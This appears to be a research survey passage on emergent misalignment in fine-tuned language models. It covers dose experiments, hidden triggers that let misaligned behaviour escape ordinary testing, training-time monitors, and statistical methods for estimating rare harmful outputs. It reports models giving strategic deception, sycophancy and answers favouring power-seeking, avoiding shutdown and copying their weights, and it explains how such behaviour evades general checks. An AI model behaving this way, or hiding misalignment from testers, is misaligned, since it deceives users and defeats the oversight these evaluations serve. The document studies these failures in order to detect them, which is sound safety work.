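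None of these curves separates mild from severe misaligned answers, and comparing when each kind first appears would be misleading. Suppose that 5% of misaligned answers are severe throughout training. When the misalignment rate reaches 0.5%, a sample of 720 answers will contain three or four misaligned ones, but there is only a 16% chance that it will include a severe one. Mild answers will usually appear first even though both rates have been rising in proportion from the start. To show that severe answers do come later, researchers would have to show that the severe share of misaligned answers rises between checkpoints, which takes far more answers per checkpoint than anyone has published.

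The same caution applies to the claim that misalignment appears late. Zhang and colleagues plotted alignment scores against training loss and mostly found a gradual decline, roughly logarithmic in the loss, with some fluctuations. Such a decline can look like a late onset. If every halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, a run whose loss falls from 1 to 1/16 has completed 80% of that fall after two halvings but has only half of its final misalignment.

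Stopping training early may also hide an existing tendency towards misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein examined the last safe checkpoints of two models, neither of which had been detectably worse than its secure-code version in ordinary testing. They then added system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. With these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and well above the secure-code version's 21% to 27%. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, much closer to its secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%).

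### What disappears first when a model is repaired

A precursor that increases along with severe behaviour may not decline at the same time. When Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on secure code, its score on their strict misalignment measure returned to normal within 35 steps. Other behaviours also declined, but some took much longer.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* reports a more worrying case, in which models still gave harmful answers after their stated intentions had mostly improved. It scored only the most harmful of ten answers to each question, so its measure is more sensitive to rare bad answers than an average would be. After training on wrong trivia answers, the three GPT-4.1 models chose harmful options in 92% of questions about their intentions, and their harmfulness scores averaged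 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training on correct answers cut the harmful choices to 9%, but the average harmfulness score fell only to 0.43, far above the original models' 0.07. A developer who used stated intentions to decide when to end the further training would have stopped too soon, particularly with the two smaller models.

### Brittle effects and internal warnings

*An Emergent Mirage* questions how robust any of these training curves are. Its team trained Qwen2.5-14B on alternating phases of risky and safe financial advice and tested it on the Betley questions every 25 steps. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

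The *Mirage* team also looked for a warning inside the model. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp internal transition around the time that misalignment appeared. To check for one, the team compared the adapter's direction of change just before and just after each step. They found a sudden turn at around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment, and later phases had many turns with no consistent relation to behaviour.

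Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a different signal in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with three seeds per training set. Every 10 steps, they recorded each model's internal activity on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far that activity had moved along seven directions, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They used four training sets to learn how these movements relate to the misalignment rate, then tested the resulting monitor on three others.

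The monitor's task was to detect checkpoints with a misalignment rate above 6%. Across 468 checkpoints, it missed 1.8% of those above the threshold and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest. In 20 of the 24 runs that crossed the threshold, it gave its warning at or before the checkpoint where the crossing occurred.

These findings are compatible because the two studies used different methods. *Mirage* looked for a sudden turn in one model's weights without fitting anything to its behaviour, whereas Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on labelled runs of the same four models it was used on. Even with calibration, the total distance moved was not enough to predict misalignment. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%, and only the full set of seven measurements distinguished them. Nghiem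 and colleagues expect that a new architecture or training method may require recalibration. Their monitor also predicts the ordinary misalignment rate, so it provides an easier way to estimate mild misalignment but does not test whether mild misalignment predicts severe misalignment.

Nadaf measured how strongly the first training step pushed the model towards a misaligned answer on each of 75 groups of prompts. The strength of this push correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far each group had moved after 375 steps. But it predicted movement about as well in a control model trained on the same insecure code with an educational purpose, so it mainly identifies vulnerable questions and is of little use for detecting whether a particular run is going wrong. The control models in this experiment also gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure-code models (1.8%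 to 5.2%), the reverse of the original GPT-4o result.

### Larger and smaller models

Two of the largest studies seem to disagree about model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the alignment gap across 13 models, including GPT-4o, for which they used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.76 when they used the share of completions scoring below 3 instead of the mean, and 0.90 for medical training. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation among their eight models. Their published averages give a rank correlation of −0.12 between size and overall shift.

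Much of the disagreement comes from the range of model sizes tested. The largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on four models with 200 billion or more. Among their nine smaller models, the correlation is only about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. Two of the four large models are versions of the same DeepSeek model, before and after chat training.

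The training differed as well. EMERGE averages over thirteen training sets and uses one learning rate for every model. Schreiber and Goldstein's main result is for insecure code alone, and they chose a learning rate for each model, so the strength of the training may differ between their larger and smaller models. For insecure code, at least, the results are fairly consistent across studies. Training on it had little effect on how the smaller models in EMERGE and in Schreiber and Goldstein's study answered general questions, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that alignment fell in all four of the large models trained on it, including one with 397 billion parameters.

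Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences, and it shows no steady trend with size. In EMERGE, Qwen3-8B changed slightly more than Qwen3-32B, while the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3 were nearly equal. With the GPT-4.1 models, the order depended on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on wrong trivia answers, the full model was the most harmful (0.80), followed by nano (0.73) and mini (0.60). After fine-tuning on insecure code, mini was the most harmful (0.56), and nano scored only 0.21. Nano is the smallest of the three, but the researchers also trained it with a much lower learning rate, so its low score may have little to do with size.

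EMERGE's figures for hallucination and weapons give some reason to doubt that a conversion factor from mild to severe answers would carry over between model sizes, because size may not affect both rates equally. In both the Qwen3 and the Gemma-3 pairs, weapons answers rose more relative to hallucination in the larger model. A factor fitted on the smaller model would have predicted only about 60% of the larger model's rise in weapons answers.

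Those are only two pairs, with one seed each, and the judges were least reliable on weapons. Size also can't fully explain the ratio, because Ministral-3-14B had a higher one than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. After fine-tuning, a small model may answer requests for help with a weapon but lack the chemistry knowledge to give a dangerous answer, which a larger model may have. Rudeness and false statements don't require such knowledge, so the rate of severe answers could rise faster with model size than the rate of mild ones.

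Small models fine-tuned on insecure code may give a tester nothing to fit, since most models below 200 billion parameters showed no reliable sign of broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice does cause broad misalignment in small models, so it is the better choice here. Even with bad advice, a tester would want to estimate the factor on at least two sizes in the same family and check it on a third, larger model before applying it to a model too expensive to test thoroughly.

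## Evidence from graded doses of bad training data

Models that give more mildly misaligned answers often give more severely misaligned ones too, but they usually differ in other ways, which makes the cause hard to identify. A dose experiment removes most of those differences. Researchers take one model, change only how much bad data it sees, and count mild and severe answers at each dose. If a single cause produces both, any dose that raises one rate should raise the other, so a dose that raised only one would be strong evidence against a common cause. Rates that rise together wouldn't quite prove a common cause, since bad data could strengthen two separate causes at once.

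The share of misaligned answers that are severe would also help distinguish switching from shifting, because it stays the same at every dose under switching but normally grows with dose under shifting. Most published dose experiments report only a single misalignment rate, so they provide much more evidence about how that rate responds to bad data than about how the rate of severe answers does.

### Diluting the bad data

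Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75%, and the effect was small. Part of this difference may arise because the models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned.

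Because this team's grader is strict, these thresholds are closer to those for severe answers than for mild ones, which may well have appeared at lower doses. The toxic-persona feature inside the model was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. The feature was therefore an earlier warning than the score, though not necessarily earlier than the mild answers that the score didn't count.

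Some forms of dishonesty appear at much lower doses. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary instruction data and tested whether models under pressure would contradict what they otherwise state as fact. With 1% bad data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell 25% below the original model's, and that of Llama-3.1-8B fell 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty with 1% to 5% bad data, and only marginal improvement when the share is reduced from 50%. If dishonesty appeared at 1% and malicious answers at 25%, that would fit the pattern expected of a precursor, but these two thresholds come from different models and datasets, and both would have to be found in the same model.

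Hu and colleagues' second test comes closer to tracking both a minor and a severe behaviour across doses. It counts an answer as deceptive if the model's reasoning agrees with its beliefs but its final answer contradicts them, and it reports several kinds of deception separately. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Bad medical data | Sycophancy | Strategic deception | All deception |
|---|---|---|---|
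| None | 7.0% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 44.4% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 18.6% | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 20.9% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 31.1% | 26.3% |

Total deception rises steadily with the dose of bad data, but the individual kinds of deception don't. With 2% bad data, strategic deception, arguably the gravest kind, nearly doubled while sycophancy fell slightly, so a tester who used sycophancy as the precursor would have had no warning. However, the percentages imply only 45 items on strategic deception, of which 11 came out deceptive without bad data and 20 with 2%, a difference of about two standard errors. Sycophancy went from 3 items to 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the total fluctuated, from 25.7% without bad data to 21.1% at a dose of 5%, 30.6% at 30% and 26.7% at 50%. With about 180 items in all, each of those totals has a standard error of around 3 points, so much of the movement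 may be noise.

The effect of a given percentage of bad data also depends on what it is mixed with. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding more general data always lowered misalignment on unrelated questions, but made the answers less coherent unless the added examples were carefully selected. With careful selection, adding 5% was enough to lower misalignment and keep the answers coherent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a weaker effect from adding unrelated chat data to bad medical, financial and sports advice. The misalignment persisted, and it depended far more on the topic of the advice than on whether chat data was added.

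The misalignment rate can be above zero even without malicious data, as Gupta and colleagues found when they trained models on odd but harmless preferences. A dose curve should therefore start from a model trained on harmless data of the same style. If researchers started from the original model instead, they would attribute any effect of the unusual style to the bad content.

### Some bad examples count for more than others

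Paulo and colleagues tested whether the number of bad examples is a good measure of dose. They sampled answers from a misaligned model, had a judge score them, and worked out which change in the weights would make the misaligned answers more likely. They then gave each training example an influence score, which is high if training on that example changes the weights in the same direction.

To check the scores, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained OLMo 3 7B from scratch on the rest, with twelve runs per condition. These are the results for bad career advice:

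| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

So removing bad data can make a model worse if the removed examples were the ones doing the least harm. The dose curve also flattens very early. A random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set. Depending on which examples were chosen, 5% of the data could produce a misalignment rate as high as 60% or as low as 20%.

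Wang and colleagues' mixture with 5% bad data contained almost the same number of bad examples, 300, but also 5,700 correct ones, and the model trained on it had a misalignment score of 0%. The models, topics and graders all differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the correct examples. But it suggests that they account for much of the drop in misalignment in mixing experiments, and that the share of bad data matters more than the amount.

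Two other results from Paulo and colleagues complicate any dose scale. Training on only the least influential fifth of the data also reduced bad advice on the original topic, from about 95% to just under 80%, so examples have low influence partly because models learn less from them. Influence scores also differ between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between different models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Repeated runs of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. The same dataset can therefore be a stronger dose for one model than for another.

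Influence scores could test the common-cause idea more directly than mixtures do. Researchers could compute one set of scores from a model's mild answers and another from its severe answers, then check whether the same training examples score highest in both. If they do, removing those examples should lower the rates of both mild and severe answers. The existing scores combine the two kinds of answers, so they don't allow this comparison.

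### More openly harmful data can do less

Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models on four kinds of bad data and compared the models' misalignment rates with separate ratings of how explicit the harm in the training answers was.

| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
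| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Among the three kinds of advice, the most explicit data produced the lowest rate of misaligned answers. This order probably doesn't hold in general, since each rate comes from a single seed and Turner and colleagues' smallest adapters gave the highest rate for financial advice. The near-zero rate for code also depends on the training method, since LoRA training on the same code made 3.4% of the answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt think the result depends on how close the easiest solution to the training task is to general misalignment, and on how much freedom the method gives the model to find a narrower solution.

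These rates don't show which model gave severe answers most often. The sports model would match the medical model's rate of severe answers if the share of its misaligned answers that were severe was 3.4 times the medical model's share, which is quite possible.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models that are more misaligned on average can give severely misaligned answers less often. Models trained on subtly wrong advice had slightly higher average misalignment scores than models trained on obviously wrong advice, but they recommended illegal acts less often. Part of this reversal may come from the grading, because the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader treated as incoherent instead of misaligned.

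Hu and colleagues found no consistent pattern either when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on subtle and severe versions of the same kinds of bad data. The severe version produced more deception than the subtle one when the data was medical (34.5% against 29.4%) or maths (31.1% against 24.3%), but less when it was code (26.8% against 31.6%). When Paulo and colleagues removed the career advice that a safety classifier rated most harmful, the misalignment rate hardly changed. A developer therefore can't safely estimate how severe a model's answers will be from how severe its training data was.

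### Raising the dose inside the model

Nadaf's steering experiment avoids the question of what counts as a dose of data because it involves no fine-tuning. Nadaf added a misaligned direction to the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while it answered. The direction came from the comparison of reckless and careful speakers. A dose of 0.10 means a push equal to 10% of the typical size of the activity, applied at three of the model's 48 layers. The model gave 700 answers at each dose, and a larger Qwen model scored them. The last column shows the same experiment with a random direction, which produced no misaligned answers at any of these doses.

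| Dose | Mean alignment score | Misaligned answers | Mean score, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94.0 | 0.0% | 95.0 |
| 0.15 | 90.9 | 0.3% | 95.2 |
| 0.20 | 79.9 | 5.6% | 95.1 |
| 0.25 | 61.5 | 19.8% | 94.8 |
| 0.30 | 38.8 | 45.4% | 94.7 |

The average score shows the change earlier than the misalignment rate does. Between the first two doses, the average fell by 3.1 points, while the random direction moved it by only a few tenths. The misalignment rate at that point was 0.3%, or about two answers in 700, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. Even if those answers had dropped from 94 to 0, they would account for only 0.3 of the 3.1 points, so nearly all of the early decline came from answers that got worse without counting as misaligned.

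At a dose of 0.20, misaligned answers can explain at most 5.3 of the 14.1 points the average has lost since the first dose. This looks more like shifting than pure switching, at least at low doses. At higher doses it's harder to tell, because Nadaf's main count leaves out misaligned answers on subjects close to the bad-advice topics. A looser count, which includes them and weights all answers equally, raises the misalignment rate at a dose of 0.25 from 19.8% to 32.3%. On that count, answers below the cut-off could explain almost the whole fall in the average.

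A falling average score does not by itself predict severe answers. Nadaf does not count them separately, and the 5.6% of answers that were misaligned at a dose of 0.20 could all have scored about 25 or all about 0. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve that shifts with the dose, and an answer counts as severe if it lies at least one standard deviation beyond the cut-off for misalignment. The severe share of misaligned answers would then grow from 3% at a dose of 0.15 to 29% at 0.30, whereas under pure switching it would stay constant. The highest dose in the table produced over 300 misaligned answers, so the existing scores could probably distinguish such different shares, even though the judge's scoring is coarse.

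The experiment also shows that the misalignment rate can fall as a model gets worse. At a dose of 0.50, the rate dropped to 5.4% because only 4.7% of the answers were coherent. Of those coherent answers, 87% were misaligned.

### Clean answers to ordinary questions

Steering pushes a model in the same direction in every conversation, whereas training data can teach it to misbehave only in some. Dubiński and colleagues showed that this can badly mislead a tester. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked them the Betley questions both in the ordinary way and with an added system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. It told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. There is nothing about harm in the prompt, but it resembles the coding tasks.

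| Model | Insecure code in training | Ordinary questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The share of insecure code in the training data made almost no difference to how GPT-4o answered ordinary questions. Even at 90%, the model looked aligned. With the coding prompt, however, it gave misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code nearly a quarter of the time.

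The choice of harmless data probably explains why dilution hid the misalignment so well. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, so the model could not tell from a request which kind of answer to produce. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, the bad examples were all code and the good ones all chat, so the model could learn to behave differently in each. In another of their experiments, the good and bad examples differed only in subject. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a second general check would have missed the problem too.

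Saxena's models were misaligned far more often with the tag instruction than without it, even when trained only on bad advice. Adding 423 examples of good medical advice that lacked the instruction to the 1,247 bad ones barely changed the rates, which stayed at 0.2% to 0.5% without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% with it.

Other remedies can leave the same gap, though not always a large one:

- **Further training on good data.** After insecure-code training, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless chats. Its misalignment rate with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, about ten times its rate on ordinary questions but far below the rates in the table.
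- **Harmless reasons for the bad code.** GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching looked aligned on ordinary questions. They gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar teaching context. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect, at 0.3%.
- **Inoculation prompting.** This method adds a system prompt during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, for example by telling the model to give wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when that prompt returned in testing, or 11.6% if it had trained on its own wrong answers instead of another model's.

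The failure here isn't that mild and severe answers come apart. They may keep a steady ratio within each context, but the tester measures the mild rate in a context where both are close to zero. Suppose 10% of a deployed model's conversations resemble its training data, and that it is misaligned in 22.3% of those and 0.4% of the rest. Its overall rate is

0.1 × 22.3% + 0.9 × 0.4% = 2.6%

If 5% of misaligned answers are severe in both contexts, the severe rate is 0.13%, while a forecast from ordinary questions would give 0.02%. The forecast would be too low by a factor of more than six even if the tester knew the severe share exactly. Sampling more ordinary questions would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this error.

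### Testing in more contexts

Testing in varied contexts solves part of the problem, because a tester doesn't have to guess the exact trigger. Three other coding contexts also raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate, including a note that the user is a professional Python programmer. Saxena trained a model to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck", and asking for "it quacks like a duck" instead produced more misalignment (23.8%) than the trained phrase did (17.5%).

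Mildly misaligned answers can help testers find bad contexts even when they predict severe ones poorly. If a context makes 22.3% of answers misaligned, 12 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If only 5% of those misaligned answers are severe, a tester who looks only for severe answers needs about 270 for the same chance. Over 1,000 such contexts, the totals are 12,000 and 270,000 answers. Once a tester finds a bad context from its mild answers, they can sample it heavily and count the severe answers directly.

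This kind of broad search works only for strong triggers. At the 0.41% rate that remained after further training, finding even a mild answer takes about 730 attempts in each context. The search also works only if some context on the list is close enough to the training data. Developers can draw up the list from that data if they know which parts are bad, but outside testers usually can't.

Some triggers would be hard to guess even after seeing the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Afterwards, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also make the model identify as Hitler. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying never did so in some training runs, but did up to 90% of the time in others. Testing the same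 list of contexts may therefore reveal the problem in one run and miss it in another.

Dubiński and colleagues doubt that wider testing reliably catches unknown triggers. They point to earlier work at Anthropic in which safety training removed all measured misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent. Changing the training may help more. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that combining inoculation prompting with training examples in which the model describes itself reduced misalignment under system prompts similar to the inoculation prompt. Even so, a low rate of misalignment on ordinary questions wouldn't show that these changes had worked.

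## Evidence from methods that estimate very rare outputs

To check whether the rate of mildly misaligned answers predicts the rate of severe ones, researchers have to know the severe rate, and counting rare answers takes a very large sample. If a model gives one severe answer in 100,000, researchers need about three million answers to see 30 severe ones, and a test across many models needs that many from each. A smaller test that finds none gives only an upper bound on the rate. Several teams have therefore developed ways to estimate such rates from hundreds or thousands of answers.

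These methods also infer something rare from something frequent, but most of them change the prompts or the model to make the same rare behaviour more frequent, instead of measuring a milder precursor. Their success therefore doesn't show that shady money tips predict advice to kill someone, but they could estimate the rate of severe answers, which is needed to test that prediction.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

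A prompt that gets a refusal 999 times in a row may get a harmful answer the next time, so every prompt has some probability, often tiny, of producing the bad output. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest such probability in a large set of prompts:

1. Take a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and measure the probability p of the bad output for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
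3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is among the prompts.
4. Extend the line to find the score, and hence the probability, to expect from the riskiest of 10,000 or 100,000 prompts.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the bad output with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it with probability 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, it falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

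The team tested this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. In most of these tests, the bad output was one fixed sentence or keyword, because calculating a model's probability of producing a fixed text takes little compute.

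In a test closer to misalignment, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights. From samples in which no system prompt made the misaligned option the more likely answer, they forecast how many would do so in the full set. Their forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with about four orders of magnitude when they instead fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts in the sample.

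The log-normal curve extrapolates from the model's behavior on typical prompts, whereas the straight line uses only the ten riskiest. The curve may simply have had the wrong shape, but the result suggests that a useful precursor has to come from near the severe end of the range. Even then, a fit to ten points is noisy, and Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in use would come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

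### Sampling from a less safe model

For most kinds of harm, no single sentence can stand in for all the harmful answers a model might give. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the total probability of such answers to a given prompt by importance sampling. They draw answers from a less safe version of the model, where harmful ones are common, and then correct for having used the wrong model:

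estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not. The probability of xᵢ is p(xᵢ) in the original model and q(xᵢ) in the less safe one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times less likely in the original model. The estimate is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

To make the less safe version, the team compared a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference as the model wrote. They kept this version close to the original by blending the two models' predictions, or by letting the original finish answers the less safe version had started. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

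It is hard to judge how accurate the estimates are for the rarest failures. The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per prompt. If a prompt produces harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 10,000, those samples contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison left out prompts whose samples contained no harmful answers, so the remaining reference values tend to be too high for the rarest failures.

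Judging errors can also distort this estimate more than a direct count. A good answer is usually at least as likely in the original model as in the less safe one, so its weight is 1 or more. If the judge wrongly flags one such answer in a sample of 500, that error adds at least 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, which is 20 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000. People can catch most of these errors by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights.

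Direct counts also help show whether frequent failures predict rare ones. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of requests, but 10,000 tries per request produced at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. This model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few tries per request, but less safe after 1,000. So even for the same behaviour, the requests on which models fail often may not show which model fails on more requests at low rates.

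The team also estimated rates of sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 leading but innocent questions for each. These behaviours are closer to the mild answers in emergent misalignment than helping with crimes is. The method worked for them too, and its savings were largest where the behaviour was rarest.

### Following a trend back to the original model

Another approach measures the failure rate in several blends of a safe and a less safe model, then extrapolates to the safe one. Logit path extrapolation blends the models at each token (a word or piece of a word) by mixing their scores for the possible next tokens. If the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line as the blend becomes safer, a line fitted to the blends that fail often will also give the failure rate of those that rarely fail.

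Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a version that measures failures in only one blend. They started with a base model and a copy that they had fine-tuned to write more secure code, and defined a family of models by

log p_α(token) = log p_base + α (log p_base − log p_tuned) + constant

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the base model. Values above 0 change the base model in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning, so insecure code becomes more common.

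ALE first generates answers at many values of α without labeling them. It uses the distance of each blend from the base model to choose an α where failures should be frequent but the trend should still be straight. It then generates 1,024 answers at that α and labels them. The share that fail gives the height of the line at that point. To get the slope, ALE calculates how fast each failing answer's probability changes with α and averages these rates.

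Suppose 12% of answers fail at α = 4.5, and the natural logarithm of the failure rate falls by 1.5 for each unit of α toward the fine-tuned model. That model is 5.5 units away, so its estimated failure rate is 12% × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. If the true slope is 1.65, the rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. This 10% error in the slope more than doubles the estimate, and the effect grows with the distance from α = 4.5.

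Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates with direct counts, all for Qwen3-8B writing code. The estimates were within a factor of three for 37 of them, at rates down to a few in 100,000. With the same number of labelled answers, a line fitted to four blends had larger errors than ALE did with a single batch. Code was easier to check because a program could test whether each answer was insecure, so these results include no errors from a language-model judge.

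### When the less safe model fails differently

The main objection to using another model's failures is that the other model may fail in different ways. Suppose a model gives nine answers that urge violence and one with deadly medical advice in every million, so its severe rate is 10 in a million. A tester then builds the less safe version by training on bad medical advice, which makes the deadly advice common but leaves the violent answers as rare as before.

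In 1,000 answers from the less safe version, the tester will probably see plenty of deadly advice and no violence. Reweighting will then give a rate of about 1 in a million, which is ten times too low. If the tester repeats this many times, about 1 in 110 attempts will include a violent answer with a weight of around 1, and the estimate will jump to about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high. Importance sampling gives the correct average over all attempts, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. A trend fitted to the deadly advice would also miss the violent answers.

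A tester can't tell from the sample that it is missing failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the observed weights can look steady because the missing failures, which would have the largest weights, are the least likely to appear. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event while penalising it for concentrating on a few ways of doing so. They estimated probabilities down to one in a billion, but for artificial events whose probabilities could be checked, such as the appearance of particular tokens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how often rare events occur from exploring what they look like. A tester needs to do both, because the estimate can be wrong when failures are missing from the sample.

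For 12 of the 41 rates in ALE's results, the model wrote whole functions, which can be insecure in several ways. Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the real failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified model's failures. The table shows seven of these 12 rates, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means the two are equal.

| Coverage | Direct failure rate | Trend estimate | Reweighted estimate |
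|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

For the eight rates with coverage above 80%, reweighting was within a factor of 1.4 of the direct count. For the other four, it was off by factors of about 5 to 77. The trend was much more accurate at low coverage, although one estimate was too low by a factor of eight. The trend's other large error was an overestimate by a factor of five at 90% coverage, so missing forms of failure don't explain all of its errors. Both methods were usually close on short expressions, where each failure took a single form.

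The trend's success at zero coverage may be partly luck. In the first row, the reweighted estimate suggests that the kinds of failure seen in the amplified model make up only about 1% of the real ones. A line that tracked those kinds correctly should also have come out far too low. It was nearly right, which suggests that the error from the missing failures was cancelled by the error from a bend in the trend. Some of the direct counts are also based on few failures, only five in the second row.

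Misaligned answers to open questions can take many more forms than insecure functions can, so coverage is likely to be a bigger problem for these answers. A tester could build two less safe models from different bad data and compare the estimates. Disagreement would mean that at least one estimate is unreliable, but both could be wrong even if they agreed, because the two models could miss the same failures.

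### Chains of severity levels

Importance sampling and the blending methods rely on a second model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, draw answers only from the model under test and approach the severe behaviour through milder levels. Their method, RareTrap, multiplies the probability of reaching each level from the one below:

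P(level 3) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × P(level 3 | level 2)

RareTrap adds a step to the severe-share calculation and sets the levels as it runs. It first runs 1,000 random prompts and sets level 1 so that a tenth of the answers reach it. It then makes small changes to the prompts behind those answers and keeps a changed prompt only if its answer still reaches level 1. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts whose answers are all at level 1 or above. RareTrap repeats the procedure with a higher level each time until enough answers reach the target.

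In one test, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often OLMo-3-7B writes at least 20,000 tokens. In the first set, a tenth of the answers had 479 tokens or more. Among answers of at least 479 tokens, a tenth had 992 or more. Among answers of at least 992 tokens, 38.5% reached 20,000. The estimate, from 2,800 answers, is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%. The rarer the event, the more this method reduces the number of answers needed compared with direct sampling. With six levels at 10% each, about 5,500 answers would be enough to estimate a rate of one in a million, though Eshra and colleagues did not validate any estimate that low.

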